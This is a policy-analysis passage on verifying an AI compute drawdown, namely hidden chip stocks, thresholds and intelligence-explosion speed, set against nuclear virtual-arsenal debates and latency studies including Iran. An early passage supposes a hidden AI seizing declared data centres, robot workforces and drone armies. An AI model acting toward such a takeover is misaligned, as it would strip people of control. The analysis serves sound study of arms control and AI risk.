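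The objection seems right about incentives, although fear of what the AI might do could still deter a government from running it. The 70% figure is one person's guess. Even if it is correct, a leader who expects a 30% chance of gaining the world's only superintelligence might accept the risk of losing a secret data centre. Enforcing the dismantling would then require a stronger punishment than bombing the site.

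The reader's better argument was that, in a world that had given up advanced computing, a hidden AI would have to build robots, more chips and eventually military forces, unless it could invent weapons that need no industry. This build-up would be conspicuous. Under Plan A, the same AI would find enormous data centres, a robot workforce and drone armies already in place, and would need to seize only a few per cent of them. On this view, a hidden AI could take over the same declared chips that make the hidden stock look small.

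The two sides of this exchange are discussing different stages. Large declared forces help the rival match a hidden AI, or build something better before the violator finishes. But if the violator gets ahead, those forces also give it more to seize. Plan A is safer while the covert project is behind, and stays safer later only if the parties can quickly protect or disable the declared chips.

### Advantage by ratio and by threshold

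The table measures advantage by ratio. This makes sense if both sides use their chips for the same work and the side with more does it faster or better. A violator with 1.1 times as many chips as its rival can run 10% more copies of the same model, and it's hard to see how this would decide a conflict. With twice as many, it may break into networks faster than the rival can repair them. If ratio is the right measure, advantage grows gradually, and the floor determines how much advantage a given hidden stock provides.

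An advantage could also come from crossing an absolute threshold, such as fully automated AI research. A project that crosses it can do something new, however many chips the other side has. In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI lists the features of AI most likely to matter to states, including thresholds that reverse the logic of deterrence and how quickly an advantage spreads to others.

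Suppose, for illustration, that automating AI research requires a model trained with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a thousand times as much as GPT-4. At the training speed given earlier for an H100, a hidden stock of 100,000 would need about sixteen years, and most of the chips would probably fail before then. But if better methods halve the required computation every year, then four years after the agreement the same stock could train an equally capable model in about a year.

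A hidden stock of 100,000 chips takes the same time to reach the threshold whether each side declares 100 million chips or none. A drawdown therefore does not create this danger, but it removes what would offset it. A rival with 100 million chips would have crossed the threshold long before, or could cross it within days of discovering that somebody else had. A joint successor might offset the danger instead if both sides could rely on it.

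If a violator's advantage depends on the ratio of its chips to the honest side's, negotiators can offset a hidden stock by choosing a higher floor. If the advantage comes from crossing a threshold, the floor helps only if it lets the honest side cross the same threshold or stop the violator from exploiting it. A floor just below the threshold could be the worst choice, because the honest side would keep many chips but still be unable to match or block the violator.

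Research matters more under the threshold reading, and a drawdown may help here. Under Plan A, researchers publish their methods, so a covert project gets some of the improvements without doing the research. If a drawdown also stopped most AI research, the violator would have to find the improvements itself. In the project member's example, it gains a factor of ten to a hundred in a decade, while a yearly halving would give about a thousand. In 2040, the violator would then be about two to nineteen months from the invented threshold, instead of about six days.

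In an extreme case, cutting the declared stock further would not help, however low the floor. Another participant in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined that the American and Chinese governments both learned of an extremely efficient algorithm for superintelligence, which each could run on hidden chips without the other's knowledge. The agreement would then survive only if both governments feared the algorithm enough to leave it alone.

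Several people consider such a discovery unlikely. In the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reply to a question about covert projects says that architectures that leap ahead while using far less computation than the frontier are rare. A participant in the other discussion estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, much of what the leading companies learn would be useless to a project with 100,000 chips. Forethought suggests strengthening this effect by favouring methods that work only at large scale and by designing the permitted software to run badly on the kind of hardware a covert project would have.

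### Whether an AI lead would compound

Unlike warheads, which cannot design more warheads, an AI that set off an intelligence explosion might turn a small lead into a large one. If it could, the initial size of the hidden stock would matter less than when the process began, and a violator could become decisively stronger before its rival had rebuilt anything.

How fast an intelligence explosion would go with few chips is uncertain, but the AI Futures Project's estimates suggest that it would be slow at first. If its rule that ten times the compute gives a fivefold speed-up also holds for reductions in compute, a covert project with one-thirtieth of the leading companies' former compute would be about eleven times slower, so an explosion that would have taken those companies one year would take it about eleven. A project with a fifth of the covert project's chips, or 100,000 H100-equivalents,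 would need about 33 years.

This agrees fairly well with the scenario. One reader worked out that the covert project would outperform top human experts only in about 2043, whereas an unrestrained race would have produced superintelligence in 2031. The reader asked why a year's work should take more than ten. The reply was that progress depends on computing power, and the covert project has very little of it. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both numbers come from the same group's modelling and nobody has observed an intelligence explosion.

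Even a project with plenty of chips would face other limits. A reader commenting on Forethought's essay points out that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If an experiment needs a week to show whether it worked, more computing power lets a project run many such experiments at once but does not shorten the week. Forethought itself says that compute shortages might prevent a software-driven explosion altogether. If compute is that limiting, a small covert project would be among the least likely to have one.

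To win a conflict, a violator would also need its gains to keep compounding outside the computer. Better software could help immediately with hacking or planning a campaign, but E would be longer if the violator also needed new factories and weapons, especially in a country left with few advanced chips and robots. The case for fearing a hidden stock of 100,000 chips at a floor of zero holds only if E is shorter than the decade or more that the other side might need to rebuild its chip industry.

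## Deterring by the ability to rebuild, and the fear of a rearmament race

A hidden stock is most dangerous when the honest side would need years to recover. One remedy is to keep every party able to recover quickly, so that a violator can expect its advantage to be brief. A virtual arsenal is an ability to rebuild weapons, maintained to deter in their place. Strategists have discussed versions of it since 1946.

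### From seizable plants to virtual arsenals

The idea was already in the American government's first plan for controlling atomic energy, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. A panel led by David Lilienthal drafted it in early 1946 for a committee chaired by Dean Acheson of the State Department. The panel had hoped to rely on inspectors, but concluded that inspection could not be the main safeguard while governments ran their own atomic industries. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the dangerous parts of the industry, including the separation plants and the stockpiles.

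The plants still had to be in some country, and the panel did not expect the Authority to hold one against that country's army. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among the nations. If one government seized those within its borders, others could seize theirs and lose little by being second. Stockpiles would be kept small and, where possible, in forms unsuited to bombs. A seizure would be an unmistakable warning, and the panel thought the government responsible would then need "a year or more" to make enough weapons to matter in a war. If rivals detected the seizure almost immediately and rebuilt at the same pace as the violator, its lead would be hardly longer than the time they took to decide to respond.

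This balance would have taken years to create. In 1946 the plants that had made the first bombs were all in the United States. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured Americans that such plants would remain there throughout the transition, which would leave the country well placed if the plan collapsed halfway. The same fact gave Soviet officials reason to worry. Equal latency might have steadied the two powers once both had it, but until then the plan offered Moscow no comparable protection. The United States took a version of the plan to the United Nations, where it failed.

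Kahn instead reached the idea by thinking about how to prepare for war. As Ford recounts, Kahn wrote in 1960 that a mobilisation base, meaning the industry and preparations that let a country expand its forces quickly, might be especially valuable under an arms control agreement. A country that can react quickly risks less by signing an agreement that its rival might break. By 1984 he was arguing that Soviet leaders who considered cheating would take the prospect of an accelerated arms race seriously.

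Kahn doubted that complete disarmament could be stable. Schell wanted it, and thought earlier plans had failed because they seemed to need a world government, which hardly anyone wanted to create. Critics of abolition objected that the knowledge of how to build a bomb would last, but in *The Abolition* Schell relied on that knowledge to deter cheating. His proposed agreement would permit and regulate preparations for rearmament, holding each nation at a defined state of readiness, and "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation".

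The book's first reviewers disliked it for different reasons. In The New York Review of Books, Lord Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, reduced its message to "agree to agree". The magazine later printed a letter complaining that he had ignored the book's main argument, that weapons can deter without existing. McFarlane (1984), in the Canadian peace movement's *Peace Calendar*, addressed that argument but objected that Schell's proposal still rested on deterrence.

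After the Cold War the idea moved closer to military planning. In 1990 two defence consultants, Ted Gold and Rich Wagner, proposed that a country could bring a weapon to within a known time of deployment and hold it there. The 1993 RAND studies described a "virtual abolition" under intrusive inspection. The major powers would rely on production capacity as insurance against breakout but keep a few finished weapons to deter nuclear attacks on their homelands. Mazarr's 1997 scheme left no weapon ready for use but let states store warheads, missiles, guidance sets and fissile material separately.

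| Scheme | What states could draw on | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal plan, 1946 | Internationally owned plants on their soil | A year or more |
| Schell, 1984 | Knowledge and regulated preparations | Set by the agreement |
| RAND, 1993 | Factories, and a few finished weapons | Months |
| Mazarr, 1997 | Dismantled weapons and stored parts | Days or weeks |

These schemes are all called virtual deterrence or something like it, but a crisis would run very differently under each. Under the 1946 plan, governments would have most of a year to talk, threaten or organise a joint response before anybody had a useful number of bombs, while under Mazarr's they might have a couple of days.

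Ford, a former American official, distinguishes two kinds of latency. A government keeps "Tier One" latency as a matter of policy, with plans, staff and a budget for rebuilding. "Tier Two" latency comes with civilian industry, whether or not anyone wants it for weapons. By 1997 as many as 40 countries may have been technically able to build nuclear weapons, most of them because they had reactors and engineers. No agreement that leaves modern industry in place can abolish Tier Two, so negotiators can only decide whether to add Tier One. In an AI drawdown, a sealed store of chips would be a form of Tier One latency.

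In 2007 Ford, representing the US government, told a conference in Nagasaki that deterring breakout from a world without nuclear weapons might have to depend partly on the ability to rebuild them. Three years later he wrote the most complete list of what could go wrong with that approach.

### What the threat to rebuild requires

Virtual deterrence works only if a potential violator believes that its victim will certainly rebuild, and will do so before the violator can gain from the violation. The two sides must also be able to rebuild at roughly the same speed, and the violator must be unable to stop the rebuilding by force. The argument is much weaker if any of these premises is false.

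Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who thought nuclear weapons made great powers more cautious, rejected the idea that the ability to rebuild weapons can deter. He wrote that factories cannot stop other factories from producing, and that only what they produce can deter. Taken literally, this argument would also mean that a missile cannot deter until it is fired. Missiles in silos deter because people can foresee their use, and a government may be discouraged in the same way if it can foresee that its rival's factories will be producing warheads within months.

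But the delay does matter. Waltz's better example was the "Hamburg grab" that Cold War planners worried about, in which an aggressor would seize one city and stop. If the defenders had to rebuild their weapons first, the aggressor could be settled in Hamburg before they finished. The defenders would then have to threaten nuclear war to recover a single city, and the aggressor might reasonably doubt the threat. Experts at the American weapons laboratories told Ford that an attacker could plan its whole campaign to finish before the victim had rebuilt.

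Waltz also doubted that latency could protect allies, since many people had questioned American promises to them even when Washington had thousands of warheads. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz disagreed, and thought a country without the ability to rebuild could rely on the protection of an ally that had it. Neither side has much evidence. The Cold War doubts were about whether Washington would use weapons it already had, while an ally relying on a virtual arsenal would also have to trust Washington to build the weapons in time.

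A victim might hesitate to rebuild. Brad Roberts warned of "wildfire" proliferation, in which one country's preparations lead others to begin theirs, and Peter Wilson, one of the RAND analysts, asked what president would restart production knowing that this could happen. David Kay, a former weapons inspector, expected problems even before that decision. He thought that if admitting a violation obliged a government to rearm, its officials would make heroic efforts not to find one. He cited the Allied inspectors who ignored evidence that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles. Raising the stakes of a response may therefore give a violator more time to exploit while the victim decides what to do.

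Great powers, though, might have no other response to each other's violations. Schell wrote in a later essay, *The Power of Abolition*, that if Russia were the violator, the United States could do nothing to stop it except return to nuclear arms. The RAND studies made a similar point, that an international force destroying a small arsenal is imaginable in North Korea but very hard to imagine in Russia or China. Because the alternatives are worse, the threat to rebuild is more believable between great powers, but deterrence also depends heavily on it.

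The threat to rebuild also has to be unwelcome to the violator. A country that fears a neighbour's much larger army might prefer a world in which both have nuclear weapons to one in which neither does. If it breaks out and its neighbour rebuilds, it gets the balance it wanted. Ford notes that writers on virtual arsenals have paid little attention to this case. It limits the whole approach, because the premises could all be true and such a country would still cheat.

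Equal speed may be the hardest condition to meet. Mazarr suggested that differences in reaction time were the most serious problem with his scheme. Acton and two co-authors pointed out that Russia continually remanufactures its warheads, while the United States made its own once and then maintained them, so Russia can probably make far more plutonium cores in a year than the United States. Mazarr also worried that a dictatorship might act faster than a democracy, whose legislature and pressure groups could obstruct a decision to rebuild.

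If the speed of rearming decides who wins, states will compete to rearm faster. Kahn gave the example of the American M-60 tank, whose best turret was a single casting that only a few foundries could make. A turret welded from several pieces would be somewhat worse, but many more factories could supply the parts in an emergency. A disarmed nuclear power would have a similar reason to prefer the warhead it could assemble quickest. Ford describes the result as an arms race in the means of rearming, which could go on for decades without anyone building a weapon.

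An agreement could in principle limit both sides to the same rebuilding speed, but it would have to cover secret warhead designs, military procedures and even the conventional missiles that one side might use to disrupt the other's rebuilding. Ford doubts that anybody could negotiate this, and it seems unlikely. A cruder limit might still help, such as an agreement to store certain parts in a form that takes months to make usable. This would slow both sides down, even if one could still rebuild faster than the other.

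Harald Müller, a German scholar of disarmament, has a different objection to virtual arsenals. He argues that they would preserve the "arsenal-keepers", institutions with an interest in preventing final abolition, and encourage people to keep thinking that nuclear war could happen at any time. He would accept virtual arsenals as a temporary stage at most. His *The Importance of Framework Conditions* sets out a path to abolition that begins by keeping every nuclear state confident that it could strike back, and then reduces arsenals to about a hundred weapons or slightly fewer.

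Müller's objection is hard to answer because the people he wants to disband are the ones who would make the threat to rebuild credible. Bruce Blair, an authority on nuclear command systems, warned that crews who had not recently practiced mating warheads to missiles would make more mistakes. A virtual arsenal therefore needs regular drills, but these preserve the institutions, and a rival could mistake a drill for actual rearmament when tensions are high.

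### Schelling's nervous world

The economist Thomas Schelling made the main argument against all these schemes. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, Schelling (1960) judged weapons by whether they made each side's deterrent secure enough that it would feel less need to strike quickly and gain less from a surprise attack. Strategists call this crisis stability, meaning that neither side gains by moving first when conflict looks likely. He turned to disarmament in 1962 with *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament*. When abolition became popular again nearly half a century later, he complained that the subject still hadn't received the thought it needed.

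Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, explains what it means to have the bomb by comparison with Switzerland's army. Switzerland doesn't really have an army, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided today. A nuclear power is likewise usefully described by a schedule of how many weapons it could produce by what date. The United States took about five years to produce its first two bombs. India, which had already built weapons, might need a few weeks or less. On this view, abolition would change the first entry in each schedule to zero and leave the later entries in place.

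Schelling then asked what would happen in a major war, which he had not seen any supporter of abolition discuss. The world of 1939 had no nuclear weapons, and within six years the United States had invented, built and used them. In a disarmed world, they would already have been invented. Once war broke out or looked likely, every responsible government would have to assume that the others were about to rebuild their weapons, and so would start rebuilding its own. Schelling thought a responsible government would also have secured fissile material beforehand, and noted that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator.

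A rearmament race is most dangerous when one government acquires its first few weapons, because it knows that its monopoly may last only weeks. It could use them on its enemy's rebuilding sites, keep building more, and demand surrender. It could threaten to use them unless the enemy stopped work and admitted teams to find and dismantle everything. Or it could strike the enemy's leaders. Schelling remarks that all of these would be in the interest of self-defence. Kahn had similarly written in 1960 that the side with a significant lead might feel it was performing a public service by stopping the race before a dangerous balance returned.

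Schelling also considered gentler outcomes. The rivals might hurriedly agree to rearm together, each building a minimum deterrent overseen by the inspectors who had been verifying its disarmament. Former nuclear powers might also make it known that they would promptly match any rearmament, which is very close to Schell's proposal. Schelling therefore accepted that virtual deterrence might exist, but he feared what would happen when it failed and concluded that this "would be a nervous world."

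Writers on both sides compare this race with the mobilisation of 1914. Germany's war plan required it to win major victories before Russia's large, slow army was ready. Once Russia began to mobilise, Germany lost part of its advantage each day it waited, so a Russian decision to mobilise was very nearly a decision for war. Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026), explains that railways and reserves made mobilisation hard to stop once it had started. Stopping was also dangerous, because a country that paused halfway would be caught unready.

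The comparison with 1914 is sound on motives, since a government can set off such a race while wanting only to avoid being caught out, and its rival cannot easily tell this from preparing to attack. It is weaker evidence that such a race must end in war. Austria-Hungary and Russia both raised the readiness of their armies during the Balkan crisis of 1912–13, and both stood down without fighting each other. The 1914 crisis was different partly because one of the powers had a plan that worked only if it moved first. A virtual arsenal would recreate that situation if the first side to rebuild could disable the other, but otherwise it might not.

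In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) replied that Schelling had overestimated what a handful of nuclear weapons can do. Bollfrass, who then worked on disarmament at the Stimson Center, borrowed an argument from the writer Ward Wilson that destroying cities does not win wars. In the American Civil War, Sherman burned Atlanta and the Union captured Richmond, but the fighting ended only when the Confederate armies were surrounded. Bollfrass also thought that powers that had given up nuclear weapons would have stopped believing they were decisive, and would have organised a swift conventional response to any violation.

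The Civil War example doesn't fully answer Schelling's case, in which the violator attacks the plants its rival would use to rebuild rather than its rival's army. The claim about beliefs is also optimistic, because even if the leaders who sign an abolition treaty think nuclear weapons are useless, their successors may disagree when they are losing a war. Bollfrass is more convincing when he says that governments would weigh the costs before rebuilding, and that the urge to strike first can be resisted. The strength of that urge depends on what they expect to gain.

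### The replies of Mazarr and Blair

Mazarr thought a rebuilding race need not be unstable, because states would be highly unlikely to adopt doctrines that called for launching weapons as soon as they were rebuilt. Ford questions this. Unless the slower side's means of rebuilding were entirely invulnerable, the faster side would have a strong reason to strike, whatever its doctrine. Ford also finds the argument odd from supporters of de-alerting, the practice of keeping nuclear weapons from immediate use. They usually say that a government under pressure will launch on warning of an attack even if its official policy is to wait. If pressure can override policy in that case, it can also do so in a rebuilding race.

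Blair replied that rearmament would happen gradually. The forces that became ready early, together with stored weapons that an enemy could not reach, would provide "ballast" for the rest of the crisis. He added that not every step would cause alarm, since the Soviet Union had raised its nuclear readiness several times during the Cold War without American intelligence noticing.

Ford calls this an astonishing concession. If a few ready weapons would stabilize the race, then having them is more stable than having none, and he wonders why anybody should give them up. His point damages the case for zero more than the case for deep reductions, because the small survivable arsenals that Glaser preferred to abolition would provide the stability Blair wants from the start. Blair's argument also skips the most dangerous period, before either side has rebuilt a stabilizing force, when a single warhead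 would give its owner a monopoly. Rearming in steps that nobody notices avoids provoking a rival only by depriving it of warning.

### A two-player example

In *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, Acton (2016) observes that virtual abolition rests on self-help, the idea that states must look after their own security. Realists normally use the same idea to explain why disarmament is neither feasible nor desirable. Acton therefore looks for conditions under which states would have little incentive to rearm merely because they fear that an adversary might. A small game shows what those conditions could be.

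Suppose two disarmed rivals are in a crisis. Each has to decide whether to race (start rebuilding) or abstain, without knowing what the other has chosen. The table gives the value of each outcome to the side making the choice. The values are invented, and higher is better.

| | The other abstains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Both sides do best if both abstain. But a side that abstains while its rival races gets the worst result, so its choice depends on trust. Let p be the probability it assigns to its rival abstaining. Abstaining is then worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Abstaining is at least as good when 3p ≥ 1 + p, which means p ≥ 1/2, so each side will hold back if it thinks the other is at least as likely to abstain as to race.

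Now suppose that both can rebuild quickly and safely. A side that abstains while its rival races can soon catch up, so the value of this outcome rises from 0 to 0.8. The expected value of abstaining is now 3p + 0.8(1 − p), which is at least as high as that of racing when p ≥ 1/6. Schell's argument works in this case, because a government could think its rival five times as likely to race as to abstain and still have no reason to race.

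Suppose instead that whoever finishes first can destroy the other's means of rebuilding. A side that races while the other abstains gains a lasting monopoly, worth 2.8, and the side that abstains suffers defeat, worth −2. Abstaining is at least as good as racing when 3p − 2(1 − p) ≥ 2.8p + (1 − p), or p ≥ 0.9375.

| Case | Race alone | Abstain alone | Trust needed to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rebuilding | 2 | 0 | 50% |
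| Fast and safe from attack | 2 | 0.8 | 17% |
| First finisher can destroy the other's rebuilding | 2.8 | −2 | 94% |

In all three cases mutual restraint is the best outcome for both sides, and neither is greedy or reckless. The cases differ in how confident each side must be in the other to keep abstaining. If each is 99% confident in quiet times, both abstain in every case. If an ambiguous drill then reduces that confidence to 90%, both still abstain in the first two cases but race in the third. Each may also guess that the drill has reduced the other's confidence, which is a further reason to race, as in the nervous world Schelling described.

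Most real capabilities would fall between the second and third cases, being neither perfectly safe nor certain to be lost. If s is the chance that the slower side's rebuilding survives an attack, and the payoffs of those two cases are weighted accordingly, the trust needed is (3 − 2.8s) / (3.2 − 2s). That is 34% when survival is 90% likely and 73% when it is 50% likely. Slow rebuilding, with which the example began, needed 50%, so fast rebuilding improves on it only if its chance of survival is above about 78%. Below that, on these numbers, both sides would be better off with slow rebuilding, provided that nobody could profit from attacking it.

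Protecting only one side's ability to rebuild is not enough. If one side's rebuilding is entirely safe and the other's is entirely exposed, the exposed side needs 75% trust to abstain, because it could lose everything but cannot disable its rival. The protected side needs 50%, three times as much as if both were safe, because it is tempted by an easy victory. Protecting the rival's rebuilding too would reduce that temptation and make the rival less fearful. This is an example of Schelling's 1960 argument that a state could improve its own military position by cooperating with a potential enemy.

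The results depend on the values used. If Bollfrass is right that a few weapons bring little, then 2.8 and −2 are too extreme and the third case moves towards the others. Leaders might also expect a race to end in war, which would make racing less attractive but would not remove much of the fear of losing the race. In the third case, lowering the value of both racing from 1 to −1 reduces the trust needed only from 94% to 83%.

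### Protecting the means to rebuild

Almost everyone who has studied virtual arsenals agrees that they must be able to survive an attack, but they disagree about whether this is possible. Schell wrote that a nation that rearms first must not be able to destroy the others' capacity to follow. Blair wanted enough of each side's reserve to survive even a surprise nuclear first strike.

Drell and Jeanloz think it is fairly easy to protect the ability to rebuild, because modern tunnelling could put the necessary equipment deep underground at scattered sites. Ford answers that burying components doesn't protect everything needed to turn them into a working arsenal. Today an attacker has to destroy a missile or the submarine carrying it, which is difficult. With a virtual arsenal, the attacker could instead hit the plant that reassembles the warhead, the store where the missile lies, the crane that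 loads it, the port, or the roads and communications between them. The defender has to protect all of these, because losing any one could prevent the weapon from being made ready.

During the Cold War, the United States spread out its Minuteman missiles so that no single enemy weapon could destroy more than one. Removing the warheads and keeping them in a few central stores would undo that protection and give an enemy several ways to disable the same missile. Schelling called this a perverse kind of dispersal. Limited transport routes between the stores and the missiles would add to the danger, since saboteurs could block them without bombs.

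Suppose rebuilding needs a chain of five different facilities, each with a 90% chance of surviving an attack. If the chances are independent, all five survive only 59% of the time, well below the 78% in the example above. If the country builds a second copy of each facility, and either copy will do, each stage survives 99% of the time and the whole chain about 95%. In the two-player game, the trust needed to abstain would then fall from 67% to 26%. This calculation overstates the benefit of duplication, because a single failure, such as the loss of the electricity supply, could disable both copies at once.

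Duplication might also ease what Mazarr called a powerful dilemma between verification and survivability. Inspectors who confirm the location and contents of every site also help to draw up a target list. A store of reserve chips would have the same problem. Secrecy would protect the sites, but nobody could then distinguish them from a hidden stock. A country that builds many sites instead can disclose them all and still expect enough to survive. But Ford suspects that only a handful of wealthy states could afford a credible system. He sees one advantage in this, since fewer countries would then join Roberts's wildfire.

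Active defences could also help. Keith Payne, a specialist on missile defence, argued that they could protect rebuilding sites from the first few weapons a violator produced. Schell also favoured defences, since a violator's small, untested force would then face a large system that its rivals had developed and tested openly. Others objected that the victim's rebuilt arsenal would also be small, so the violator's own defences could defeat the retaliation meant to deter it. Müller suggested keeping each country's defences too small to stop the missiles that the other powers could assemble together. This works only if those powers would combine against the violator, and when there are only two rivals, the victim may have no partner.

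## What latent and standby arsenals have done in practice

No two rivals have ever agreed to replace their weapons with virtual arsenals, but governments have long lived with the ability to build weapons. More than thirty countries have been able to make the material for a nuclear bomb, but only ten have built one. The Soviet Union kept factories ready to produce biological weapons in wartime. The United States and Russia store warheads that they could load back onto missiles.

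### Statistical studies of nuclear latency

Matthew Fuhrmann's book *Influence Without Arms* (2024) examines whether nuclear latency deters. Fuhrmann, a political scientist, treats a country as latent once it has a plant that can enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, because making this material is the hardest part of building a bomb. Over several years, he and a group of nuclear engineers identified about 250 such sites in 33 countries. In a 2024 talk at UCLA, he said he couldn't be certain they had found every one. A missing plant would have little effect on a test of deterrence, since a plant can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. But the data describe open latency, so they are a poor guide to hidden stocks.

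One of Fuhrmann's tests covers pairs of rival countries from 1946 to 2010 and measures how well their foreign policies align by how similarly they vote at the United Nations. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one country in a pair opens an enrichment plant, and the similarity of their votes then rises from 50 to 58 points. Over the same years, it rises from 50 to 53 in comparable pairs where neither country opened a plant. The method, called difference in differences, attributes the remaining five points to the plant. Fuhrmann also matched and weighted the pairs to make the comparison fairer.

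The results depend heavily on what the latent country seemed to want. If its programme was restrained, meaning it had the technology but wasn't racing to build a bomb, alignment with its rival improved by 8–12% for at least six years. If it was racing, as Iraq was in the 1980s, alignment worsened by 10–32%. In the book's other tests, restrained latent countries had fewer international crises and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons, while countries racing for a bomb faced arms races and a significant risk of attack.

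These estimates face a selection problem, because countries in danger are more likely to seek latency. A simple comparison might find latent countries in more conflicts even if latency protected them. Fuhrmann's method looks only at changes, so it removes any constant hostility, but it can't remove a danger that grew at the same time as the nuclear programme. If a country builds an enrichment plant because its neighbour is becoming more aggressive, their relations would have worsened anyway, and the estimate makes latency look worse than it is. Restraint could look better than it is, because a government that feels safer may both slow its nuclear work and get on better with its rival.

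In Fuhrmann's theory, deterrence depends on what a rival believes a government is doing, but he coded what the government was actually doing. At UCLA, he pointed out that officials within one government can disagree about what a rival is doing, as Israeli officials have about Iran. He had planned a mostly statistical book but came to regard the statistics as secondary to the case studies.

Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2017, after comparing measures of nuclear latency with military and bargaining outcomes. They found that latency invites coercion and does not deter other countries, and they expected it to do Iran more harm than good. Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, counts them among the sceptics. For the opposing view, he cites an earlier study by Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, which found that latent countries were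 less likely to become targets in disputes.

Part of this disagreement could come from averaging. The midpoints of Fuhrmann's ranges are a 10% improvement for restrained programmes and a 21% deterioration for the others. At those values, a study that pooled all latent countries would show a benefit only if more than about two-thirds of them were restrained. Averaging can't fully explain the disagreement, because the studies use different outcomes and different measures of latency, but it could hide a real benefit for some countries. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) later wrote that "very little is actually known" about latency, which still seems fair.

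### Threatening to build

In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the book's opening chapter, Fuhrmann explains why restraint should matter so much. A latent country can threaten to build nuclear weapons if a rival crosses some line, and the rival may hold back to avoid this. He calls this deterrence by proliferation. But if the rival thinks the country will build the bomb whatever happens, it has no reason to hold back and may prefer to attack while it still can. The threat to rebuild after an AI drawdown would work the same way, so each side would have to believe that the other would stay disarmed if nobody cheated.

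A latent country can also threaten to build a bomb and then use it, which Fuhrmann calls deterrence by delayed attack. Or it can practice deterrence by doubt, letting others wonder whether it already has a bomb. Restraint weakens deterrence by doubt, because a country that convinces others it has no bomb also shows them that it can't retaliate at once. Successful inspections in an AI drawdown would have the same side effect.

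After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein ordered a crash programme to build a crude nuclear bomb by April 1991. The American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might already have a weapon to use against his troops, but this doubt did not stop him from attacking. The ground war began on 24 February and Kuwait was free four days later, several weeks before Iraq's target date. This is close to the case Waltz worried about, in which the fighting ends before anyone can finish a bomb. Fuhrmann agrees, and thinks latency is useful against a rapid invasion only if the country is within days of a weapon.

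Rivals also have to notice a latent capability for it to deter them, so one that exists only in principle may deter very little. In the early 1980s, Belgium and Argentina could have built a bomb in roughly the same time, but only Argentina had an active programme to make the material for one. Other governments worried about an Argentine bomb, and Fuhrmann finds no sign that they gave much thought to a Belgian one. In the late 1950s, though, when Belgium was preparing to host a plutonium extraction plant, the CIA expected strong pressure there to build nuclear weapons if France and West Germany did.

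### Iran's failure to deter

Iran is the hardest case for latent deterrence because it seemed to have what the theory requires. In October 2023 it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks, and it had stopped its dedicated weapons programme in 2003. The war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel threatened Iran's vital interests, which should have made its threats believable. Brewer judges that Iran arguably met all three of Fuhrmann's conditions (the technology, high stakes and a programme not plainly aimed at a bomb) and so should have been able to deter an attack.

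Iran's strategy seemed to work for about six months. The United States twice declined to censure Iran at the IAEA and persuaded its European allies to hold off, partly because it feared that Iran would expand its nuclear programme in response. Iranian-backed groups attacked American forces in the region 19 times in ten days before the United States retaliated. In January 2024 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said on television that Iran had already achieved deterrence without a bomb. Iranian officials seem to have taken American caution as proof, but the United States also wanted to stop the war from spreading and might have been cautious anyway.

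Israel was much less cautious. On 1 April 2024 it bombed Iran's consulate in Syria, and Iran replied with more than 300 missiles and drones. While they waited for Israel's response, Iranian officials began saying openly that an attack on their nuclear sites could lead them to build nuclear weapons. Israel then struck only some air defences near a nuclear site, and Iran may have concluded that the threat had worked.

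By the end of October, Israel had killed most of the leaders of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and had destroyed Iran's best air defences along with twelve machines for mixing missile fuel. Iran was now in more danger than in April, yet its officials made fewer threats to build a bomb. Brewer argues that they had come to believe such threats would invite an attack.

Iran was secretly moving closer to a nuclear weapon. From about March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence detected work on computer modelling, metals and conventional explosives that could help Iran build a bomb. By July, American agencies had dropped their usual statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. By early 2025 Iran was reportedly looking at ways to make a crude bomb quickly. According to Brewer, this work became a key factor in Israel's decision to attack in June 2025.

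The timing formula helps to describe Iran's dilemma. Once its leaders doubted that they could finish a bomb in time to deter anyone, they had good reason to shorten B. But a shorter B gave Israel less time to stop them, and so more reason to attack at once. Israel saw the research as a race for the bomb, though Iran's leaders may have seen it as insurance.

One could reasonably defend Fuhrmann's theory by saying that Iran had given up restraint by 2024 and so no longer met the theory's conditions. But this defence makes the theory less useful to a government, because whether a country counts as restrained then depends partly on how an enemy interprets its secret activities, and the country may not learn that interpretation until it is bombed.

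### What the strikes left

In June 2025, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, senior commanders, and scientists it accused of weapons work. The United States then bombed the underground enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the tunnels at Esfahan. The strikes set the programme back significantly, but Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium survived in tunnels too deep for American bombs, according to Brewer. The IAEA had estimated this stock at about 440 kg just before the war. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs.

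Estimates of the setback varied widely. A leaked preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was as much as two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, since a country that has kept its enriched uranium can run a few centrifuges long before it has rebuilt an industry. In a chapter written before the strikes, Fuhrmann expected countries to be able to rebuild bombed nuclear sites within a few years, because an attacker can't realistically kill everyone who knows how.

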